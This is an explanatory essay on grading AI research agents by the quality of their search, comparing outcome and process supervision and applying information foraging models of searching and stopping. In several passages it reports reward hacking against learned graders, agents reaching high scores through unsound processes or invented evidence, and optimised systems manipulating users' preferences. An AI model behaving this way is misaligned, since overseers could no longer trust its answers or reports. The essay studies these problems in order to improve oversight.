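# Judging AI research agents by the quality of their search

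## What does it mean to judge a research agent's search?

A research agent is an AI system that answers a question by repeatedly searching, reading or experimenting before it reports a conclusion. Most use a large language model connected to a search engine and a web browser. The MiroMind Team's *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark comparing thirteen such systems, notes their growing use in finance, healthcare and legal analysis, where mistakes can have serious consequences. The people who train and oversee research agents have to decide whether to judge only the conclusion or also the search that produced it.

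Suppose a doctor asks two agents whether a new drug keeps patients with heart failure out of hospital. The first agent runs one query, opens the manufacturer's press release and answers yes. The second opens the same press release, then looks up the trial in a public registry to check whether it was designed to measure the result the company announced. It also searches for trials in which the drug failed, and finds one that is too small to be conclusive. It then gives the same correct answer as the first agent.

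A grader who sees only the answers gives both agents full marks, but that grade doesn't show how each would have handled a misleading press release. If the main result had been disappointing and the company had announced a flattering side result instead, the first agent would still have answered yes, while the second would probably have noticed the mismatch with the registry.

Over many questions, the difference would show up in the scores. If one press release in five misleads, the first agent gets about 80 of 100 such questions right, and the second gets about 90 if it catches half of the misleading ones. But scoring the agents requires knowing the right answers, and nobody knows them for many of the questions people most want to ask a research agent, such as what a policy will do over twenty years. For those questions, the search itself is some of the only evidence an overseer has.

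### The loop, and the record it leaves

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, describe the usual design as a cycle of thought, action and observation. The model writes some reasoning, makes a tool call, receives what the tool returns, and starts again with all of that in view. Their agents have three tools. One takes a query and returns the titles, addresses and snippets of matching pages; one opens a page; one finds a keyword in an open page and returns the text around it. The last action is the answer, with citations. If $\tau_t$, $a_t$ and $o_t$ stand for the thought, action and observation at step $t$, a run of $T$ steps leaves the record

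$$\mathcal{H} = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_T, a_T).$$

This record is the agent's trajectory. The first drug agent's trajectory has three steps (search, open, answer) and the second's has seven or more.

Developers commonly train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes the result as repeated "think—search—rethink" steps under sparse feedback, since a long run may earn a single score at its end. OpenAI used a second model to grade its own agent's responses against known answers or, on open-ended tasks, against rubrics, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report that most work on search agents uses a simpler reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one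 and 0 otherwise.

The arithmetic of a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes the consequence plain. The developer samples a group of attempts at the same question, gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, and computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the two drug agents were two attempts by one model, both would earn a reward of 1 and get the same advantage. A positive advantage would then reinforce the glance at a press release along with the careful check. If every attempt in the group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the differences between the attempts. *ARBOR* (2026) starts from this problem and proposes rewarding the search process.

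During training, agents often answer correctly without finding the supporting evidence. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked a 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia that many groups have their agents search. For 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, the snapshot lacked documents that annotators had marked as supporting evidence. An agent rewarded only for final answers still got 1,697 of the 3,321 right at least once, presumably in large part by recalling the answer from the model's original training. On 831 of those questions every attempt was right, so training favored no attempt over another. On the other 866, roughly a tenth of the training set, the agent was rewarded for searches that could not have found the marked evidence. When the researchers added the missing documents and retrained, accuracy rose by two to six percentage points, more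 than the differences between the training methods they were comparing.

Testing, like training, has usually judged only the result. The MiroMind Team finds that most benchmarks for these systems score only the final report. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "high-score illusion", in which an agent can score well through a wasteful or unsound process, even one that relies on invented evidence.

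### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision means rewarding or grading an agent only on its final answer, while process supervision means rewarding or grading it on the steps it took to reach that answer. The best-known comparisons of the two are now old and concern mathematics, where a "step" is a line of working.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. One version of the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, and another learned from final answers alone. They gave wrong answers at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%. Human annotators then checked the working in solutions with correct answers, and found at least one mistake in 11.4% of the first model's solutions and 19.8% of the second's.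 The annotators often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a test of answers alone would have missed this gap almost entirely.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) studied harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked about 800,000 individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and the researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. It scores a whole solution by the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. Given many candidate solutions to each problem, this grader picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On a set of recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers. The experiment used the graders only to choose among finished solutions,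 not to train the model that wrote them. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nevertheless presented it as a gain for safety as well, because the method trains a model directly towards reasoning that people endorse.

Human step labels are expensive, so later projects looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the main one, in which the model finishes the problem many times from a given step, and the share of correct finishes becomes that step's score. This avoids the expense of human labels, but it requires a known answer, and it still measures a kind of outcome: whether a step tends to lead to the right answer. For example, if most press releases are accurate, an agent that opens one and stops there would score well.

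Meanwhile, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a striking success with outcome supervision in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model by rewarding correct final answers and, with equal weight, correct formatting. During training, the model's accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its own work and try other approaches, though DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing either.

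Attempts to reward the individual steps of a search have since become more common. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes two, CriticSearch and PPR. CriticSearch gives a second model the complete trajectory and the correct answer and has it grade each turn. PPR trains a dedicated grader to apply written principles such as relevance and consistency. The paper points out that neither has been tested on questions that take dozens of searches to resolve, where step-by-step credit should matter most.

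### The case for judging the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the general argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay on the strategy of the research organisation Ought. They describe a spectrum of machine learning systems, from those made of steps that people understand and supervise directly to those that developers optimise as a whole for a final result. They give a literature review as an example of a task that calls for the first kind. To find out whether iron supplements would help, a person might clarify the question, search for candidate papers, discard those that studied the wrong population or had a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. The reader trusts the summary because the steps make sense, without having seen how similar summaries turned out.

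They give two reasons to prefer judging the process over judging the outcome. First, outcomes for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and much theoretical research are difficult or impossible to collect, so a method that depends on them leaves AI strongest at tasks with quick feedback, such as holding people's attention. Second, a sufficiently capable system that developers optimise for a measured outcome will eventually find ways to raise the measurement without achieving its purpose. Uesato and colleagues add that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction gains by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action separately, as it happens, a later shift in the users' preferences doesn't increase the reward for the earlier action.

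There is now some direct evidence that different reward schemes can produce research agents that differ as the two drug agents do. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of an agent on final answers alone and another with an added reward for connected, cited evidence, which only correct runs could earn. They took questions from the BrowseComp benchmark that the agents had all answered correctly and counted the web pages each agent cited. The average was 3.8 before reinforcement learning, 3.5 after training on answers alone and 4.3 with the evidence reward. In case studies, the answer-only agent tended to settle on a candidate that fitted the last few clues without checking the other conditions.

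The habit also reduced accuracy. When the researchers gave the larger agents twice the working space they had in training, the answer-only agent scored 18.9% on BrowseComp, below the 20.5% it scored before reinforcement learning. The agent with the evidence reward scored 24.8%. On three other benchmarks, the answer-only agent ended within about two points of its starting score, so the loss is less general than the BrowseComp figure suggests. The agent with the evidence reward still scored higher on all four.

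### The case for judging the outcome

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems and then abandoned them for systems trained end to end, which were much better. A developer who tracks any single measure of success can almost always improve it by optimising the whole system for that measure, but the individual steps then lose their separate meaning.

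Final answers are much simpler to grade than search steps. Checking an answer against a key takes a line of code, while grading a step requires someone to define the standard and pay for the judgement. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models early in its project. The team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, and repeatedly retraining the grader took too many resources. These problems are worse for search. *ARBOR* explains that estimating the value of a step can mean returning the agent to that point and running new searches. The step is then labelled either correct or incorrect, even though qualities such as how sensible a query was are matters of degree.

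DeepSeek also complained of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with a learned grader in a way that defeats the grader's purpose. This can also happen with learned graders of outcomes, and DeepSeek used neither kind of grader for its reasoning tasks, but a grader of steps gives the model many more judgements to exploit.

People may also not know the best method. DeepSeek left its model's reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might keep the model from finding better ones. A search checklist could do similar harm. If every medical answer had to have three independent sources, an agent that went straight to the one definitive trial would lose points.

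Zhao and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison of outcome-only and step-level training. They trained agents with one outcome-only method and three methods that assign credit to individual steps, using the same data and code, in five combinations of model and tool format. The outcome-only method had the best average accuracy in three of the five. The step-level methods also skewed how much the agents searched. One gave more credit to actions near the end of a run, and its agents searched less. Another rewarded each retrieval that raised the model's estimated probability of the correct answer. In the strongest setup, its agents searched about three times per question, compared with 1.7 for the outcome-only agents, but were no more accurate.

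That result is a reason for caution about step rewards, but it applies only partly to the drug case. All three step-level methods derived their scores from the known answer and spread them over the run. None scored a query on whether it was sensible, or a source on whether it was good, as a human reviewer would. The agents also searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, mostly with a limit of four tool calls per question, so careful checking had little chance to help.

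Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can check the answer. Uesato and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest. DeepSeek's successes came in mathematics and programming, which belong to the first group. An agent trained on checkable questions may carry good habits over to uncheckable ones, as a defender of outcome supervision could argue, but the agent that learned to cite fewer pages carried a habit over too. An overseer can also read a trajectory without using it as a reward, which avoids the work of step-by-step training, but the overseer must still know what to look for.

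Process signals are measurable features of an agent's trajectory that might show how far to trust its conclusion. Examples include a count of sources, a search for contrary results and a decision to stop early. Information foraging theory, a body of models of how animals and people search, suggests others. Which of these signals predict a reliable conclusion, and which could an agent learn to produce without doing the work they are supposed to indicate?

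## What do information foraging models say about searching and stopping?

Information foraging theory adapts models that ecologists built to explain how animals look for food. A bird has to decide which berries to pick and when to fly to another bush, much as a doctor reading about a drug has to decide which documents to open and when to try another database. A research agent faces similar choices, and the models treat them all as problems of using limited time well.

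The ecological work began in 1966, when Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka published a paper on how an animal should feed where food comes in patches. A related paper by J. M. Emlen appeared alongside it. Pianka (1988), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that foraging theory did not exist in 1965. He and MacArthur weighed the benefits of feeding against the drawbacks and concluded that an animal that rarely meets food should eat almost anything it finds, while one surrounded by food can pass over poor items because it will soon find a better one. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov published a theorem about when to leave a patch.

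Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied these models to human searchers, replacing the energy an animal gains with the value of the information a person gains. They compared querying a document collection to a wolf hunting, and filtering incoming news to a spider waiting at its web. They used optimal strategies to describe advantages that searchers could adapt towards if nothing else got in the way, without assuming that people search perfectly. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, stated the theory more fully, with patch models for how long to stay in one place, diet models for which items to pursue, and scent models for how people judge an item from cues before they open it.

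### When to leave a patch

A patch is a cluster of information that is cheap to exploit once the searcher has reached it, such as one website or one page of search results. Gains in a patch usually slow down, because the searcher finds the easy items first or because later documents repeat earlier ones. Let $g(t)$ be the total gain after $t$ minutes in a patch and $T$ the time it takes to travel to the next. If all patches are alike, the searcher's long-run rate of gain is

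$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t + T}.$$

The best time to leave is the $t$ that makes this rate as high as possible. At that point the derivative is zero:

$$R'(t) = \frac{g'(t)(t+T) - g(t)}{(t+T)^2} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^*+T} = R(t^*).$$

The left side of the last equation, $g'(t^*)$, is the forager's rate of gain at the moment it leaves the patch. The right side is its average rate over the whole cycle of travelling and searching. A forager should therefore leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the best average rate available overall, a result known as Charnov's marginal value theorem. Staying longer raises the average until that point, because another minute in the patch yields more than an average minute, and lowers it afterwards.

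Suppose a doctor is collecting trials of a heart failure drug from a series of databases. Each holds ten relevant trials, and she finds them quickly at first and then more slowly, so that $g(t) = 10t/(t+4)$. She has five after four minutes and would never quite reach ten. The theorem's condition becomes

$$\frac{40}{(t+4)^2} = \frac{10t}{(t+4)(t+T)},$$

which simplifies to $t^2 = 4T$. The best stay is therefore $\sqrt{4T}$ minutes.

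If getting into each new database takes 9 minutes, she should stay for 6 minutes and leave with six trials, which is 0.4 trials a minute over the full 15 minutes. If it takes only 1 minute, she should stay for 2 minutes and leave with about 3.3 trials on average, or 1.11 a minute. She should therefore stay longer when switching databases takes longer. In both cases she leaves relevant trials behind, because the model maximizes only how fast she collects them.

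Leaving too early or too late can lower the rate of collection surprisingly little. With 9 minutes of travel, a doctor who stays for 3 minutes and one who stays for 12 both collect 0.357 trials a minute, only 11% below the best rate. The total a searcher collects is therefore weak evidence of whether she left at the right time.

When patches differ, let $\lambda_i$ be the number of patches of type $i$ that the forager meets per minute of travel. The long-run rate is then

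$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(t_i)}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i t_i},$$

and the best plan satisfies $g_i'(t_i) = R$ for every type worth entering. In other words, the doctor should work each database down to the same rate of return. If her best overall rate is 0.4, a database that holds five trials and follows the same kind of curve deserves about 3 minutes, compared with 6 for one that holds ten. A database with a single relevant trial starts at only 0.25 a minute, so she should skip it if she can recognise it in advance.

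Pirolli and Card applied the theorem to Scatter/Gather, a browser that sorted a large document collection into clusters and showed typical words and titles for each. Users picked promising clusters, and the browser pooled their contents and split them into new clusters. Eventually a user listed the titles in one cluster and saved the relevant ones. The titles came in no useful order. If a share $P$ of them is relevant, judging a title takes $t_s$ seconds and saving a relevant one takes a further $t_h$, then the expected gain is

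$$g(t) = \frac{P\,t}{t_s + P\,t_h}.$$

Finds increase at a constant rate as the user reads through a cluster, so a user who has chosen a worthwhile cluster has no reason to leave before the end of the list. Ranking the titles by likely relevance would produce more finds early and fewer later. The model predicts that users would then collect more per minute and spend less time in each cluster.

When there is a deadline, the best action depends on the time left. To model this, Pirolli and Card timed four researchers, including themselves, as they used the browser, and worked backwards from the deadline to calculate the best sequence of actions. Early on, when few of the documents in view are relevant, it is best to keep splitting clusters. Later, or once a cluster contains a higher share of relevant documents, it is best to list the titles and collect the relevant documents.

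In simple laboratory tasks, people often behave much as the theorem predicts. In a 2025 conference talk, *The marginal value theorem (usually) tells you when it is time to move ...*, Wolfe gives the example of berry picking, in which people tend to stay longer in a patch when the next one is further away. This tests the direction of the effect, which is easier to predict than exact leaving times.

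### Which items to take

The diet model concerns items that a forager meets one at a time and can either take or ignore. Item type $i$ has value $e_i$, takes $h_i$ minutes to handle and turns up $\lambda_i$ times per minute of searching. For the types that the forager takes, the long-run rate is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i e_i}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i h_i}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is one minute of searching, and the sum is the time spent handling what is found in that minute. The best diet comes from ranking the types by value per minute of handling, $e_i/h_i$, which ecologists call profitability, and adding them from highest to lowest, each only if its profitability beats the rate available without it.

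Say that item A is a full trial report, worth 10 units of information and taking 5 minutes to read, and that the doctor meets one for every ten minutes of searching. Taking only these reports gives her

$$R_A = \frac{0.1 \times 10}{1 + 0.1 \times 5} = 0.67$$

units a minute. Item B is a long news article worth 3 units that takes 6 minutes to read. Its profitability is 0.5, so she should skip it. If trial reports turn up half as often, the rate from A alone falls to $0.5/1.25 = 0.4$, and B becomes worth reading. This is MacArthur and Pianka's conclusion in numbers: scarcity broadens the diet.

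How often she meets news articles doesn't affect whether she should read them. Reading them pulls her overall rate towards 0.5, which is a loss whenever she could otherwise get 0.67. If she met ten articles a minute and read them all, her rate would drop to about 0.50. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which is no more worth reading when more of it arrives. The model also implies that a forager should either always take a given type of item or never take it.

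Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, tested the diet model on eight people who used Scatter/Gather to find as many documents on a topic as they could in a collection of 742,833. Experts had identified 56 relevant documents for each hard topic, 303 for each medium one and 865 for each easy one. The model treated clusters of documents as prey and predicted that people would select more clusters on easier topics, which they did. The predicted numbers, based on what Pirolli describes as a coarse approximation, were within about 25% of the actual ones.

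He also checked whether people became choosier as the options improved. For each of 533 cluster selections, he compared the average relevance score of all the clusters on the screen with the score of the best cluster the user passed over. The two were strongly correlated, as the model predicts. This is weak evidence, because a screen full of high-scoring clusters would tend to raise both numbers even if users had picked at random.

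The diet model makes strong assumptions about the forager. Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, lists them, including that foragers recognise every type of prey instantly, perfectly and without effort. But a reader usually has to guess what a document contains from its title or a snippet.

### How scent guides the search

Information scent is the cues, such as a title or snippet, that a searcher uses to guess how valuable a source is before opening it. To test the idea, researchers need a way to score how well those cues match the searcher's goal without asking the searcher.

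Pirolli tested three ways of scoring clusters in Scatter/Gather. The simplest counted the words that a cluster's summary shared with the topic description. Another measured whether the words in the two texts tended to appear in similar contexts across the collection. The third was based on theories of memory, in which attending to one word makes associated words more active. He compared each score's ranking of the clusters with 151 selections that the eight users made on medium topics. All three predicted the selections far better than chance. Counting shared words did well for such a crude measure, but 56% of clusters shared no words with the topic, and it could not rank those clusters against each other.

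The memory-based score became part of SNIF-ACT, a computer simulation of a person clicking through the web. In Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, the scent of a link $L$ for a goal $G$ is

$$IS(G, L) = \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in L} W_j S_{ji}.$$

Here $i$ runs over the words of the goal and $j$ over the words of the link. The association strength $S_{ji}$ comes from counts in large collections of text, and is high when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. For someone seeking medical treatments for cancer, a link containing "patient" has some scent because "patient" and "medical" often appear together. The attention weight $W_j$ shrinks as a link gets longer, so adding words can't increase the link's scent without limit.

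The simulated user doesn't always choose the strongest scent. On a page of links, the probability of choosing link $n$ is

$$P(n) = \frac{e^{IS(n)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{IS(j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how random the choices are. With $\tau = 1$ and three links of scent 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the page gains another link of scent 3, the first link's share falls to 40%, although its own text hasn't changed.

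The first version of SNIF-ACT adapts the marginal value theorem to model when a user leaves a website. The simulated user leaves when the expected gain from continuing, divided by the time it would take, falls below the average rate of gain from similar searches elsewhere. The simulation assumes that the user knows all these quantities.

Fu and Pirolli tested this version on recordings of four people, who thought aloud while equipment tracked their eyes. Each person had to find a set of film posters for sale, and the date of a comedy show along with a photograph of the performers. In 91 link choices, they picked the link with the strongest predicted scent 19 times, the runner-up 15 times, and the first link on the page only twice. Scent helped predict which links people chose, but its top prediction was right only about a fifth of the time. The evidence on leaving was much weaker. Average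 scent dropped on the last page before people left a site, but with so few departures the drop could easily have been chance ($p = 0.56$).

The first version also assumes that people read every link on a page before choosing. In the second, the simulated user reads from the top and may settle for a link that seems good enough. After each link, the simulation updates the appeal of reading on, clicking the best link so far, or going back a page. The appeal of going back is

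$$U_{\text{back}} = \bar{S}_{\text{previous}} - \bar{S}_{\text{current}} - c,$$

where $\bar{S}_{\text{previous}}$ is the average scent of earlier pages, $\bar{S}_{\text{current}}$ is the average scent of the links read so far on this page, and $c$ is the cost of going back, set at 5. Suppose that earlier pages averaged 10 and that the links on this page score 10, 8, 6, 4 and then 2 for all the rest. After five links the current average is 6, so going back has an appeal of −1. After eight links the average has fallen to 4.5 and the appeal has risen to 0.5. By then going back is the likeliest action. The user's own recent experience has replaced the perfect knowledge that the first version required.

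Fu and Pirolli tested this version on a larger dataset of 590 sessions from 74 people working on 16 tasks, half on Yahoo's help site and half on the internal website of PARC, the Palo Alto research centre where Pirolli worked. They compared how often the simulation chose each link with how often people did, and did the same for a simpler model in which clicking depended on a link's position on the page. The scores below are $R^2$ values, where 1 would mean that a model accounted for all the variation in people's choices.

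| Model | Yahoo help site | PARC internal site |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| SNIF-ACT, first version | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| SNIF-ACT, second version | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The second version scored 0.80 on the Yahoo site and 0.73 on the PARC site for predicting how often people went back from each page. These are strong results, but the test conditions were favourable. Fu and Pirolli excluded the least visited 30% of pages, discarded sessions in which people used a site's search function, and returned the simulated user to the real users' path whenever the two diverged. Because everyone stayed on one website, the test covered going back a page but not abandoning a site.

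When Fu and Pirolli let the simulations run freely, the second version found the target pages less often than people did on the easy tasks. It was still the better model of people, partly because it failed where they did. On four hard tasks, neither the participants nor the second version found the target, but the first version often did. Fu and Pirolli suggest that the right links were near the bottom of the page, where only a simulated user that read everything would reach them.

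### Simple rules for giving up

A real forager would have trouble using the marginal value theorem as a stopping rule, a condition for ending a search. Green points out that prey arrive one at a time, so the true gain curve is flat except for a jump at each capture. A forager can't read a gradually falling rate from it. Eliassen (2009) adds that the forager needs to know the average rate for the whole habitat, which it must either learn or inherit.

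Ecologists have therefore studied rules that use only what a forager can observe. The best known is the giving-up-time rule, under which the forager leaves after a fixed time without finding anything. The doctor might abandon a database after three minutes without finding a new trial. *Fishing for the Right Words* (Wilke, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2009) sets out the main rules and the environments that suit them.

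| Rule | When the forager leaves | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | After a set number of finds | Every patch holds the same amount |
| Decremental | When a tendency to stay runs out; each find shortens the stay | Patches differ little |
| Fixed time | After a set time, whatever it has found | Items fall at random across patches |
| Incremental | When a tendency to stay runs out; each find lengthens the stay | A few patches are rich and many are poor |
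| Giving-up time | After a set time without a find | A few patches are rich and many are poor |

The right stopping rule depends on how each find changes the doctor's estimate of how many trials are left in a database. If every database holds exactly ten trials, each one she finds leaves one fewer to discover. If a few databases hold dozens and most hold almost none, an early find suggests that she has reached a good one. When trials are scattered at random across databases, these two effects cancel out, and finds give her no reason to stay longer or leave sooner.

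Green shows how much this information can be worth. In his example, patches vary widely, and a forager that has made $x$ finds in time $t$ estimates its current rate as

$$\frac{\alpha + x}{\beta + t},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe what it expected before it arrived. With his values of 0.5 and 0.1, the estimate starts at 5 finds per unit of time. A tenth of a unit without a find halves it to 2.5, while a single find in the same period would raise it to 7.5. A forager that uses this experience as well as possible averages 8.07 finds per unit of time, but one that ignores it averages 4.60, a loss of 43%. Failing to distinguish large patches from small ones costs only about 1%. These figures belong to one example, as Green stresses, but they show that a forager's own results can tell it far more than a patch's outward appearance.

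The best rule here also looks ahead. A forager whose current rate is disappointing may still do well to search a little longer, because another find would reveal that the patch is rich. The biologist John McNamara captured this in a general condition, which Green reports: stay while

$$\max_S\,[\,G_S - \gamma T_S\,] > 0.$$

Here $S$ is any plan for continuing, $G_S$ is its expected gain, $T_S$ is the time it is expected to take and $\gamma$ is the best long-run rate. The forager should stay if some plan for continuing is expected to gain more than the same time would bring on average elsewhere. This condition is difficult to calculate in practice, which is one reason to study simpler rules. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* (2016) gives knowledge about the environment a value separate from any immediate reward.

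### Do people adjust their rules?

Wilke and colleagues tested whether people change their stopping rule to suit the environment. Sixty German speakers in Berlin each saw a string of nine letters and typed nouns they could make from it, earning €0.20 for each one. They could move to a new string whenever they liked, but had to wait 25 seconds for it. Each string was a patch, and the wait was the travel time. The session lasted up to an hour.

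The researchers had ranked the strings by how many words each contained. They gave half the participants strings from the middle of the ranking, which were similar in quality, and the other half strings from the two extremes, a mixture of rich and poor. Optimality theory predicts that finding a word should extend the time spent on a string more in the mixed group, where it is better evidence that the string is rich.

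There was almost no difference between the groups. In both, people stayed on a string about 13 seconds longer for each word they found, and typical stays were similar. Of the two strings that every participant saw, most people spent longer on the easier one, but the extra time was no greater in the mixed group. Only one measure differed in the predicted direction. In the mixed group alone, having found more words made people slightly less likely to leave. That difference was small and borderline statistically significant.

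People did respond to the string in front of them. They were 2.5 times as likely to leave a string 30 seconds after their last word as 5 seconds after it, and they were also more likely to leave if the previous word had taken a long time to find. They stayed longer on strings with common letters, which usually contained more words. Letter frequency was therefore a form of information scent, because it gave people a clue to a string's quality before they had found any words.

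The participants were not using the classic giving-up-time rule, though. In about half of the strings, the participant had earlier waited longer between two words than they waited after the last word before leaving. A fixed time limit would have made them leave during the earlier wait.

They also tended to stay too long. Wilke and colleagues calculated that if everyone had left each string after 70% of the time they spent on it, they would have found words about 10% faster, and 50 of the 60 would have done better. Animals also overstay in almost all studies. One possible reason is that travel in nature carries risks that experiments leave out. Another is that foragers focus on the wait for the next item and so undervalue the several quick finds they would make in a new patch.

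The lack of adjustment is partly excusable because letter frequency let both groups predict a string's quality to some extent, which would have narrowed the difference between their best rules. But an earlier experiment by the same team had no such clue. Participants fished in a series of identical-looking ponds on a computer screen, and the team could calculate how the best rule for leaving a pond depended on the distribution of fish. The best rule changed dramatically with the distribution, but people used much the same rule throughout.

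Wilke and colleagues suggest that people may have a general habit of preferring whatever has recently produced quick results. They also note that a forager has to visit many patches to learn how much they vary. After excluding the first 20 minutes as a learning period, they had a median of only 13 strings per person to analyse. With so little experience of an unfamiliar environment, people may do better with a rule that works fairly well in many environments than with one tuned to a pattern they have barely had time to notice.

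## Do foraging models fit an agent whose conclusions must be reliable?

Foraging terms are easy to apply to a research agent, but the models' advice may not suit one, because it is designed to achieve a high rate of gain, while an overseer wants a true conclusion.

### Patches, scent and cost for an agent

A research agent's patches are query results and websites, and its scent comes from titles and snippets. Searching takes time and tokens, the word fragments that developers count and pay for when a model reads or writes. It also uses up the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. A long, useless page takes up that space until the agent's software removes it.

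*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) reduces an agent's search to two actions. The agent can "select", reading the next unread document in a list it already has, or "spawn", creating a new list (for example, with a new query) and reading its first document. This is the forager's choice between staying and leaving, except that the agent can return to any earlier list where it left off.

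West and Dragut (2026), in *PatchScout*, give an exact definition of a patch for an agent that also follows links. If a query returns the results $s_1, \ldots, s_k$, and $N_d(s)$ is the set of pages within $d$ links of result $s$, the patch is

$$\mathcal{P} = N_d(s_1) \cup N_d(s_2) \cup \cdots \cup N_d(s_k).$$

With ten results, eight links on each page and a depth of three, a patch can hold 5,850 pages. An agent can't read all of them, so it needs a rule for when to leave.

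Under the marginal value theorem, a forager should leave each patch sooner when travel between patches takes little effort. For a research agent, travel means issuing a new query, which takes little more effort than opening another page. An agent following the theorem would therefore take the easiest finds from each query and move on. That suits someone gathering many documents, but it is riskier for someone who has to get one trial's result right.

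### Which adaptations make tested predictions?

Some recent uses of foraging theory are analogies. In *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) apply it to people who question a chatbot. A person on the web can compare many patches by their scent, but a chat is one long patch that grows with each answer. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that trust takes the place of scent, with people judging what an answer will be worth from the chatbot's reputation and their own experience with it. They also point out that chatbot users can't see what other sources exist, so they can't judge what they are missing. They call the paper a thought experiment and its hypotheses unverified. Still, the description fits an overseer who reads only a research agent's final report and can't see the pages the agent passed over.

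Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, argue that people are moving from gathering information to growing it. In their analogy, a user plants a prompt, prunes the output, weeds out errors and harvests the result. They fit published studies of chatbot users into this scheme, but they offer the shift from foraging to farming as a hypothesis and don't test it. The analogy describes the user better than the agent, which still has to forage on the open web to produce the result.

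Mostafa and Saha (2026), in *RunAgent SuperBrowser*, apply foraging ideas to a working web agent. The agent keeps a list of dead ends, much as a forager remembers a poor patch, and uses the wording of a task as scent when it chooses between a search tool and a full browser. They make three predictions, none of which concerns when to leave a patch: the agent's context should stay roughly the same length during a run, an agent that forgets its failures should repeat them, and a small control such as a drop-down arrow is usually a better target than the large label beside it.

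Mostafa and Saha found that the context stayed between 46,000 and 59,000 tokens over 41 steps, but they measured this on a single task. They left for later the experiment of removing components one at a time to see what each contributes. They also report success on 89.47% of 66 tasks, but no whole number of successes gives that percentage (59 would give 89.39%). They call the analogy with human browsing "load-bearing" in their introduction but describe it as a source of design ideas in their discussion.

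West and Dragut tested rules for leaving a patch on the live web. Their system collects pages on a theme, such as the websites of American universities. One part writes queries, another follows links, and a third labels each page as relevant or not. The system's realised rate in a patch is $G/\tau$, where $G$ is the number of relevant pages among the first $\tau$ it visited there. It can also estimate the patch's scent, the average probability that its ten most promising unopened links lead to relevant pages. Each of the main rules makes the system leave when one of these numbers falls below the average rate from earlier patches. The scent rules are closer to Charnov's theorem because they estimate what the next few pages will yield.

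In runs of up to 10,000 page visits, the system found 86.8% of the 197 accredited American law schools when it used one scent rule to decide when to leave a patch, but 25.4% when it switched patches at random. This is good evidence that rules for leaving a patch affect what an agent finds.

No rule was best on every theme, though. When the system looked for university programmes that support autistic students, most patches contained nothing. The average from earlier patches fell towards zero, so almost any patch seemed good enough by comparison, and the system stayed too long in worthless ones. A fixed threshold did best on that theme. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), an artificial agent trained to forage for simulated apples also stayed in patches longer than the theorem prescribes, perhaps because it lacked the complete information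 that the theorem assumes.

### Where a high rate of gain is the wrong aim

The same experiments show that a search can have a good rate and a poor result. On the university theme, 86.2% of the pages visited by the rule with the best rate were relevant, but they covered only 4.4% of the 1,928 universities. A scent rule had a lower rate, 77.7%, but covered 20.3%. Another rule based on the realised rate visited 2,457 pages in a patch centred on the University of Chicago's website, and 2,399 of them were relevant. Staying there was correct by the rule's own measure, which counted every relevant page equally.

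An agent can make the same mistake about the truth of a claim. Suppose twenty news sites have rewritten the heart failure drug's press release. An agent that reads all twenty finds relevant pages at a high rate but learns almost nothing about whether the release is misleading. The registry entry takes longer to find and adds only one page to the count, but it could overturn the answer.

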